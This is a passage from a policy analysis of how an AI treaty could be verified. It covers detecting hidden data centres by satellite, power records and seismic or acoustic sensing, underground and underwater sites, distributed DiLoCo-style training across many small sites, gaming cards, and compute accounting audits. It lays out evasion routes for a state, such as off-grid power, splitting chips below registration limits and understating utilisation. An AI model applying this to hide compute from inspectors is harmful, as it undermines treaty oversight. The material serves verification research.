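The disagreement is partly about which task the classifier has to do. Recognising a data centre in an image of one is easier than finding one in a whole country, where even a good classifier produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, so readers can't estimate from their paper how many false leads a national search would produce.

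Searching a whole country also takes far more money than a research group has. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one pass over all of China would cost about $140 million, and images sharp enough to show cooling fans would cost more. A major government could afford this, and it has its own satellites. It could also send people to check a thousand false leads, or ask the other state to explain them.

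Public researchers therefore first learn that a data centre exists, then use satellite images, permits and company statements to learn more about it, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used these methods to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025. It was looking only for large sites, so the other 85 percent is not necessarily hard to find. But Epoch AI also warned, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier stopped working, and the warning applies to companies that have no treaty to evade.

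### Construction is easier to see than operation

Satellite images are much more useful for tracking construction than for assessing a finished building. The Federation of American Scientists used images from public sources to track a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna declared the steel structures complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was still only nearing completion in August.

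Images from this stage can also show the layout of the foundations before a roof covers it. The layout may indicate how many rows of server racks a hall will hold, which helps analysts estimate its capacity. Much less is visible after completion. Cars in the car park, for example, show only that people are working there.

Most data centres take between 18 and 30 months from first plans to operation, so satellites usually have many chances to photograph the work. An analyst who becomes suspicious of a building years later can still check its construction, because older images are easier to obtain than new ones. A state that built a secret data centre before signing an agreement would also have left this record, unless it converted a building originally constructed for another purpose.

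Thermal images may help with finished sites, since they can show whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows heat from working cooling systems and substations at a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. That site is among the largest in the United States, so the image does not show that the method would work on a 10 MW building. The bitcoin mine also shows that a warm building full of computers need not contain AI chips.

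Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. But they need permission to enter a state's airspace, and a state with something to hide could refuse.

### Other buildings with the same steady load

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than during the day. A data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat, and a utility's records would show this. Those records are less useful for finding a data centre if many other customers have a similar load.

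In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a figure of about 500 from the same work. The number of such data centres has presumably risen since. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Pilz and Heim thought their estimate was probably too low because it missed many companies' own data centres and many in China. Governments searching for undeclared compute in China would therefore lack a complete list of data centres where they most needed one.

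Like data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A load of 10 MW is therefore not enough to show that a site is an AI data centre, but any one country has few enough such loads that inspectors could ask for an explanation of each.

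The list grows quickly below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, and hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges have loads of similar size. A hidden 100 kW site would be among millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone.

Satellites and electricity records can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A plain building with no visible cooling towers might still use more electricity than its owner can explain, and the records would narrow the search to one address. Other countries can take satellite images without the suspected state's permission, but electricity records come from a utility that the state may own. Inspectors would therefore need either the right to install their own meters or some way to check the utility's figures against the output of power stations.

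Internet traffic is a weaker guide because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training travel over the site's internal network. The traffic that leaves the building is modest, and the operator can eliminate it by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

### Why the 10-megawatt line moves

Satellites detect a data centre's heat and meters measure its electricity use, so the largest data centre that could escape them is best measured in megawatts. The amount of compute it could hold depends on how much power each chip needs.

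Published estimates of power use differ even for the H100. The lowest, from Koopmanschap and Barten, is 1 MW for every 1,000 chips, or 100 MW for 100,000. Scher and Thiergart give about 6 MW for 5,000, which scales to 120 MW for 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 MW for 100,000, of which the chips themselves use about 70 MW and other processors, power supplies and the network use the rest. It gives 200 MW as a plausible upper figure. On these estimates, a 10 MW site could run between 5,000 and 10,000 H100s.

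Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which compounds to 10.5-fold over five years. A 10 MW building that could run 10,000 H100e with one generation of chips could run about 100,000 with the chips sold five years later, and it would look the same from outside. If the improvement slowed to 1.3-fold a year, the five-year increase would be 3.7-fold.

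A covert project would benefit from this trend only if it could get the newer chips, either because chips continued to leak past inspectors or because the state made its own in secret. If inspectors tracked all new production, the compute that the project could fit under 10 MW would stop rising.

Weak chips have the opposite effect. A site of 10,000 H100e would need about 67,000 of Nvidia's H20s. Even if each drew half as much power as an H100, the site would use more than three times as much electricity as one with H100s, well above the threshold. A state hiding mainly older or weaker chips would therefore need larger sites than the H100 figures suggest.

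### Electricity from off the grid

All of this assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites, aircraft and power monitoring would each be only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100e, and would fail against one of 10,000. They base these ratings on judgement rather than tests, and don't rule out a hidden site of any size between those two.

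A state can avoid leaving electricity records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any scale, and say that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators may make private power plants common. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least a hundred reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. They conclude that setting up hundreds of megawatts in secret would be difficult but feasible for a state.

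Generating power on site keeps a data centre's consumption out of the utility's records but creates other visible evidence. At Colossus, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. The turbines stood in rows in the open, and their exhaust stacks were easy to recognise. xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A gas plant also needs a pipeline, and a diesel plant would need deliveries. At 40 percent efficiency, a 100 MW diesel plant would burn roughly 600,000 litres a day, or about twenty road tankers.

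A data centre with its own fossil-fuel plant is most exposed while it is running, because fuel has to keep arriving and the generators add to the heat from the chips. A nuclear reactor or a dam would not need these regular deliveries. But power stations are large and well documented, and inspectors could compare how much electricity a station generates with how much it sends to the grid.

### Underground sites

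Building a data centre underground hides its halls from satellites, but its heat still has to reach the surface through air vents, cooling towers or a flow of warm water. A 100 MW site has to get rid of as much heat underground as it would above ground.

Digging is usually the most exposed stage. A well-known recent example is a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. At the end of January 2025, the Financial Times reported satellite images of a construction site there of about 600 hectares, which US intelligence officials expected to become a wartime command centre (AsiaNews, 2025). Main construction had begun in mid-2024, according to Babel's *China is building a military command center in Beijing*, so the project was in the press within about seven months. Signs at the site prohibited photography and drones, and guards refused to discuss it, according to Global Construction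 Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*.

What lies underground is much less certain. The images show deep excavations, from which military experts infer that there are bunkers, according to Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025), quoting the newspaper, reports that Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, described "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways". Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, began his assessment with "If confirmed". A former intelligence official identified the site as a command centre because of its size and because it is partly buried.

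The reporting is about bunkers and military leaders, so it is not evidence of a hidden data centre. It does show that a state cannot count on excavating a very large site near its capital unobserved, and that observers may see an excavation clearly without being able to tell what will go into it. A computing hall inside a command complex might look no different from the rest, and a government would have a plausible reason to keep inspectors out. The case is not evidence about whether smaller excavations would be detected, because any that went unnoticed would not have been reported.

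A finished underground site can stay out of public view for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Elusive Chinese Submarine Cave* describes a submarine base, built into a cave, that had existed for nearly three decades before commercial satellite images showed it to the public. Rumours of the base had circulated for years, and intelligence services may have known much more. Commercial satellites have also become much more common since then.

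An old mine or tunnel would spare the state most of the digging. Teague and colleagues mention mines and excavated cavities as hiding places, where the state could pass off construction as mining or civil engineering. The data centre would then be easier to detect in operation than during construction, because of its heat and electricity supply. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from underground compressors and fans, but only from close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that damping the vibration might defeat them.

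Maintenance is the least revealing stage here. Technicians can walk to the machines, as in any other data centre, and their visits look like those of other staff.

### Underwater sites

An underwater data centre is a set of sealed capsules of servers on the seabed, cooled by the surrounding water and connected to the shore by a cable for power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW, and its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial capsules off Hainan and a partly submerged facility near Shanghai, which was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

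Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100e in this way. The site would draw 150 to 200 MW, at least 600 times as much as Microsoft's. At 2 MW per capsule, it would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Submarine cables could supply the power, since existing ones carry several times as much, and cooling would be easier than on land.

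Maintenance is the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs are simple for a person beside the machine, such as unplugging and reconnecting an optical connector, but in present designs a crew has to lift the whole capsule to reach it. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead of making repairs, but this would take a lot of money and time.

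Once in operation, the site would be hard to find because its heat would disperse in the sea. In Teague and colleagues' most detectable open-water case, a current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. A calm lake or inlet would warm by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper water mixes less with the cold water below. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at the surface.

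Sound travels further, and transformers in the capsules would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the mains. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could hear this from 5 to 20 kilometres away, though the loudness of the source is uncertain by 15 decibels either way. A foreign navy would usually have to place the device in the coastal state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would be weak evidence of a data centre. If the agreement allowed it, a small robotic submarine could take clear sonar images of the seabed.

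Construction is much easier to detect. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules' steel hulls require similar skills and shipyards. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that such a site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find one that has switched off its transponder. A state might avoid detection at this stage if it laid the cable before the agreement began or presented it as part of a wind farm. It would still have to send out ships for repairs, which the same satellites could detect.

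Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building. This seems right, because a working data centre is well hidden under the sea, but building or repairing one there is conspicuous.

### Ordinary buildings

They worry more about a data centre hidden inside an ordinary factory or warehouse. Using an existing building requires little new construction, the equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, and people going in and out don't attract attention. Construction and maintenance, the stages that expose an underwater site, therefore reveal very little here.

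Hidden chips are most exposed when they are running, because they need power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 H100s in one place, since a site that small would not stand out. The chips would draw 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart are mainly concerned that a state could link many such sites into one training run. They also expect that a state could hide the liquid cooling that some of the newest chips need, although it might be distinctive.

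A site of 100,000 H100e would be harder to place, because few buildings use the 100 MW or more it would need. But some heavy industry does use that much, and a data centre in a large industrial complex might add only a fraction to the load. Inspectors could not then identify it from satellite images or the complex's total power use alone. They could compare the complex's electricity use with its output, since a smelter that consumes far more power than its metal requires is using the power for something else. To do this, they would need rights of entry, production records and some reason to choose that complex over others.

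Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres, so they would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory and treat the search for secret sites as a second line of defence. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI, so inspectors who searched every large data centre would spend most of their time in buildings with no AI chips. Other governments would still have to look for buildings holding any chips that the state had set aside before signing.

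Intelligence services have sharper images than the commercial ones, along with intercepted communications and informants, but they do not publish their detection limits, so public evidence cannot show how well they would find a hidden data centre. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged US agencies to develop ways of locating large amounts of foreign compute without the other state's cooperation. It proposed combining satellite and infrared images with human sources, intercepted signals and chip records, much as the agencies already track the materials for nuclear weapons. The recommendation suggests that outside experts, at least, do not assume the agencies can already locate such compute reliably.

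## Could the compute be spread over many small sites?

Splitting a hidden stock of 200,000 H100e among twenty sites would shrink each building to about the size at which satellites start to miss undisguised data centres. In the earlier example, it also cut the largest secret training run to a twentieth, because each site worked alone. A state could recover most of that loss by training one model across all twenty sites. Until recently the links between distant sites were too slow for this, but newer training methods need far less communication.

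### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of data. Each group computes a gradient from its batch, which is a list of numbers showing how each weight should change. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, and no group can start its next step until the exchange is complete. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, developers also divide it among several chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

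Link speeds fall steeply with distance. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the extreme example of training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. One exchange of gradients would take about eight days. Training required about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take some 5,000 years.

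### Many local steps, then one shared update

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which makes exchanges rare. One round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
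4. The sites average the differences, use the average to update the shared starting copy, and begin the next round from the result.

With M sites, the averaged update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start is the shared set of weights at the start of the round and θ_m is site m's weights after its H steps. Subtracting Δ from θ_start would simply give the average of the sites' models. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, the model turns out much better if the sites treat Δ as a gradient and add momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward.

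If sites exchange updates every H steps instead of every step, they send 1/H as much data. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss in quality. Sites can also compress each update by sending only the largest changes, at low precision, and saving the rest for later rounds.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *Covenant-72B* to train a language model with 72 billion weights. Each site took 30 steps per 20-minute round and compressed its update 146-fold. An uncompressed update would be 288 GB at 32 bits per weight. The table compares how much data one site would have to send during those 30 steps and how long that would take over a one-gigabit-per-second link.

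| Method | Exchanges | Data sent | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30 | 8,640 GB | 19 hours |
| One update after 30 steps | 1 | 288 GB | 38 minutes |
| One compressed update after 30 steps | 1 | 2 GB | 16 seconds |

The combination cuts the data about 4,400-fold. The pause between rounds averaged 70 seconds, including the time to download and apply the other sites' updates, so the sites spent 94.5 percent of their time computing.

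Each of these sites needed enough memory for a full copy of the model. Other groups split the model so that each machine holds only a few layers. The machines then have to communicate at every step, but Avraham and colleagues compress the data they exchange about a hundredfold, so that an internet connection can carry it.

### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B used the most training compute of the published internet runs in the table below. The FLOP figures use the standard rule of six FLOP per weight for each token (a fragment of text) the model processes.

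| Run | Weights | Tokens | Chips | FLOP | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 82% of time computing |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | not given | 2.9 × 10^23 | not given |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s (400 H100e) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% of time computing |
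| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s (15 H100e) | 7 × 10^20 | 65% of data-centre speed |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | mostly consumer cards (about 40 H100e) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of data-centre efficiency |

Orion-100B has the most weights but used little compute, because its developers stopped training after two days to save money. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the run as a test of whether single chips in five American data centres could train so large a model together. Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, whose 330 contributors joined and left throughout the 40-day run. Its reported speed and efficiency imply a pool of about 40 H100e.

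Time spent computing does not measure how good the resulting model is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data have improved since, so the comparison may hide some loss in quality from distributed training. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. A checkpoint from Consilience's first run scored 24.2 percent, about what random guessing would achieve.

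All these runs used far less compute than frontier runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. That puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times more than Covenant-72B. Frontier runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and if that growth has continued, the gap in late 2026 is closer to a factor of 10,000.

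Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, fast enough to catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. Growth has been slower since INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about fifteen months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year, and the later runs in the table are smaller. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a much larger model on the same network.

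The gap mostly reflects how few chips these projects had, so it is a poor guide to what a government could do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes decentralised training, which pools a community's machines, from distributed training, which uses several clusters. A covert government project would be distributed. It would own all its machines, so it would not have to recruit strangers or guard against sabotage by them. Its hidden stock might also be hundreds of times larger than the 400 H100e used for Covenant-72B.

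### What a state would lose by splitting its chips

DiLoCo works less well as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, using 10,000 sites would be equivalent to dividing the compute by six. The table applies this rule to 200,000 H100e running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. The last column gives the size of a single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

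| Sites | H100e per site | Compute divided by | Equivalent run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 6.3 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Twenty sites working together would be worth more than half as much as the same compute at a single site, and could match a run eleven times larger than any one of them could complete alone. Even 12,500 tiny sites working together would be worth more than three sites of 10,000 H100e working separately.

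The rule extrapolates from eight sites, so the figures for hundreds or thousands are speculative. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests a smaller slowdown. It models networks of small "islands" of chips and finds that islands with enough memory to hold the model train almost as fast as the same chips in one data centre, unless the links between them are slow. An evader might get that memory by removing memory chips from other devices and soldering them onto its own boards.

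Splitting the chips across sites also has some advantages. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the whole run. Google's newer version of DiLoCo lets the other sites carry on and updates the failed one when it returns. In a simulation of 150,000 chips that each failed about once a year, a single system that could shrink to exclude failed chips did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for sixteen loosely connected groups. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that the method can combine different generations of chips in one run, which would suit a hidden stock of smuggled, diverted and falsely retired hardware.

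A state could also link its sites with dedicated fibre instead of relying on the public internet. Large companies are already building data centres connected this way, and a government could do the same for twenty sites, perhaps under cover of a military or telecommunications network.

AI training is becoming easier to spread over many sites. Developers now often improve a trained model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. Sites can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely need to wait for one another. The largest example Epoch AI gives of this approach is INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. However, its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a single location.

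### More sites to keep secret

A site of 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images or power records. But every site needs premises, electricity, deliveries, a network connection and occasional visits from a technician. Suppose each site had a 0.1 percent chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would be exposed that year is 2 percent with 20 sites, 18 percent with 200, and nearly 100 percent with 12,500.

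If one site were exposed, the others could continue training, and an owner could plausibly describe 16 chips in an office as a small company's server. But inspectors could then trace other sites through shared suppliers, staff or network connections. Separate purchasing and cover companies would make those links harder to follow, but would also require more people and paperwork.

Distributed sites have to keep exchanging updates, so network traffic links them in a way that a single-site project avoids. With 20 sites and Covenant-72B's compression, each site would send 2 GB and receive nearly 40 GB about every 21 minutes. That is not much for a business connection, and the state could encrypt it, vary its timing or hide it in other traffic. Foreign intelligence services would usually need access to the country's networks to notice the pattern, but inspectors who had already found one site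 could look for it directly.

### MIRI's analysis

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has proposed an agreement that would halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. Its draft would require states to register every cluster above 16 H100e. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between machines, or work together over a network. The draft would therefore prohibit distributed training on unregistered chips. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an evader could split thousands of chips into groups below the limit and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

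Rahman assessed this with a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to larger networks. The resulting paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), finds that limits based only on computing speed favour older chips with a lot of memory. A limit of 16 H100e allows about 50 Nvidia A100s. With 80 GB each, these have 4,000 GB of memory in total, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s. A site with more memory can train a larger model and loses less efficiency to communication.

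MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 GB per cluster. In the simulation, this reduces the largest model that one unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a model of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more to develop. In an earlier summary, MIRI said the change nearly doubles the cost of a frontier-scale model.

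MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. It expects the parties to locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement begins, which would leave few for a covert network. It also argues that a project with tens of thousands of sites would need so many technicians that somebody would report it, especially if the treaty protected and rewarded whistleblowers. Once one site was found, challenge inspections could expose the rest of the network. The simulator supports the cost and size figures, but MIRI's confidence about detection is based on judgement.

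That judgement is more convincing for large runs than for small ones. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100e can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. With the loss rule above, matching Grok 4 in a year would take about 16,000 such sites, in line with MIRI's "tens of thousands". Matching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take only about 130 sites, or perhaps 650 under the new memory limit. A security service might be able to manage a few hundred server rooms. For comparison, Epoch AI considers a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP similar in scale to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

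MIRI's evader also keeps every site below the registration limit, which makes each one easier to explain if someone finds it. A government willing to give up that excuse could use twenty sites of 10,000 H100e. It would lose less efficiency and have far fewer sites to protect, though each would be easier to find. The best balance depends on how well foreign governments can find medium-sized data centres, and the evidence is weakest for sites of that size.

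### Why chip tracking matters more

Spreading a project over many sites hides its buildings but does not reduce the number of chips it needs. By the rule above, 200 sites would need nearly three times as many chips as one site to produce an equally good model in the same time. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to concentrate on tracking chips. If many data centres can act as one, inspectors can't judge how large a run is possible from the largest building they find, but they can still get an upper limit on its size by counting the missing chips. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart warn against exempting small data centres from monitoring.

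The strength of this argument depends on how complete the chip records are. No one could have used public figures for the end of 2025 to rule out a hidden Chinese stock of a few hundred thousand H100e. A state with such a stock could use only as many chips for one run as it dared to put in a single building, unless it used distributed training. That might let it use nearly all of them, though less efficiently.

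### Consumer graphics cards

Tracking also requires defining an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to cover only designated chips, as US export controls do. Gaming graphics cards could fall outside the definition, and shops sell them to the public without recording where they go.

Consumer-grade graphics processors can train language models over the internet. Pluralis Research used more than 1,700 of them to train a model with 7.5 billion weights. Its later run, Pluralis-8B, achieved a utilisation of about 22 percent, judging by its reported speed, compared with about 34 percent for the data-centre baseline.

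Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 GB of memory and trains models at about a sixth of the speed of an H100. At Pluralis-8B's utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 9,000 of these cards a year, or perhaps two or three times as many allowing for losses from coordinating so many machines. A government could plausibly buy that many through ordinary distributors without attracting attention. A run the size of Grok 4's would need at least 440,000 cards drawing about 200 megawatts, so gaming cards would be a poor substitute for hidden data-centre chips at that scale.

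Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, shows how much ordinary hardware people can bring together. Epoch AI calculates that the project's peak speed, sustained for 100 days, would have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But Folding@home recruited openly, while a covert project would have to buy machines or secretly take over other people's.

MIRI's memory limit would not close this gap, because gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory than data-centre chips. Rahman notes that rendering farms that use it would fall well below the limit. The limit on computing speed would still apply to any site with about 100 or more such cards, if the agreement counted them as AI chips. Smaller groups of cards would escape both limits, so inspectors would have to find them through bulk purchases, network traffic or informants.

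## How much could be run unseen inside declared data centres?

A state could also carry out a forbidden training run on declared chips, in a data centre that inspectors visit regularly. The inspectors could easily find the chips, but they couldn't tell what the chips were computing by looking at them.

Baker and colleagues treat unseen computing inside declared data centres as a separate problem from finding hidden data centres. Inspectors must show that the owner's reported work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. The reports must also be true, so Baker and colleagues add a check that each declared model and its outputs came from the work described.

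### Compute accounting

Inspectors would check known data centres by *compute accounting*, which works much like a financial audit. The unit is the chip-hour, or one chip for one hour, and the accounts have to balance:

chips × hours = declared work + declared idle time + unexplained remainder

A data centre with 1 million H100e has 336 million chip-hours to account for every fortnight.

The owner first logs every job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log for AI companies in which each entry gives the chip-hours used, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research also include the code and datasets, and entries for running a finished model include the model's name and the amount of text processed. Cloud companies could supply a second set of records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes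 audits in which these companies would work out each customer's total compute from allocation logs and bills.

Inspectors then compare the log with evidence that the owner can't easily rewrite. An inventory of the chips gives the total number of chip-hours. Power meters can show whether chips logged as idle are working. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash of all network traffic entering or leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes, and it doesn't reveal the data. The owner would have to show, on request, that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic.

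Finally, inspectors pick jobs at random and rerun them, or parts of them, on machines they trust. Suppose that 6 percent of the logged work, measured in chip-hours, was fictitious. If inspectors picked 50 jobs in proportion to their size, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one fictitious job.

Rerunning jobs can't expose work that is missing from the log, so inspectors must check that the logged chip-hours add up to the total available. An owner can also overstate how long a genuine job took. If a training run reached 40 percent utilisation and the owner reported 35 percent, an eighth of the logged chip-hours would be free for other work. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

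### The 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen designed their scheme for companies that want to prove they are slowing down. A company would regularly publish how it divides its compute among uses such as serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and other research. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make AI more capable from 66 to 20 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs audits of this kind, unless the plan is to shut the chips off.

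Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their proposed audit would not hold up against companies with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. The published allocations are shares of all the compute a company uses, in chip-hours weighted by the power of each chip, so the 6 percent is most naturally read as a share of that total. The figure is a projection, and auditors have not yet measured an error rate in practice. Dean and Larsen also published quickly, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

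Even a small percentage matters when the declared stock is large. In a declared cluster of 1 million H100e, 6 percent of the chip-hours is equivalent to 60,000 H100e running continuously. That is at least six times as many chips as an undisguised building could hold before satellites began to detect it. At 40 percent utilisation, 60,000 H100e could perform 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a fortnight, more than Epoch AI's figure for a training run on the scale of GPT-4, and about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

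The hidden amount grows with the declared stock. By rough figures for late 2026, 6 percent of the chips in the United States would be about 2.2 million H100e, and 6 percent of China's about 300,000. The same error is also large compared with a tight limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute. If the true share could be 6 points higher than the reported one, a company could use 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows, without the audit detecting it.

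The figure for companies may not apply to states. A government could increase the error by putting pressure on auditors in its own country or ordering a company's staff to cooperate in a deception. But foreign inspectors working under a treaty might have stronger rights of access than a company's auditor, which would reduce the error.

How much a state could hide also depends on the rule inspectors enforce. Dean and Larsen would have auditors decide whether each project makes AI more capable, but they admit that this category is hard to define. Mislabelled research is one of their biggest worries, partly because it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A treaty that only limited the size of training runs would avoid much of this difficulty, since inspectors would not have to judge what a project was for.

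### What a power meter can rule out

Inspectors can measure power with their own equipment, without trusting the owner's chips or software, but the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of arithmetic. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format and the numbers involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a 25-fold range in energy per operation on an Nvidia A100.

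They calculated the most hidden work that a perfect meter would fail to rule out, as a share of the chip's peak capacity for declared work. Two limits apply, and the lower one decides the result. The hidden work can use only as much energy as an honest explanation of the reading would allow, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

hidden share ≤ (1 − declared share) × relative speed of the hidden work

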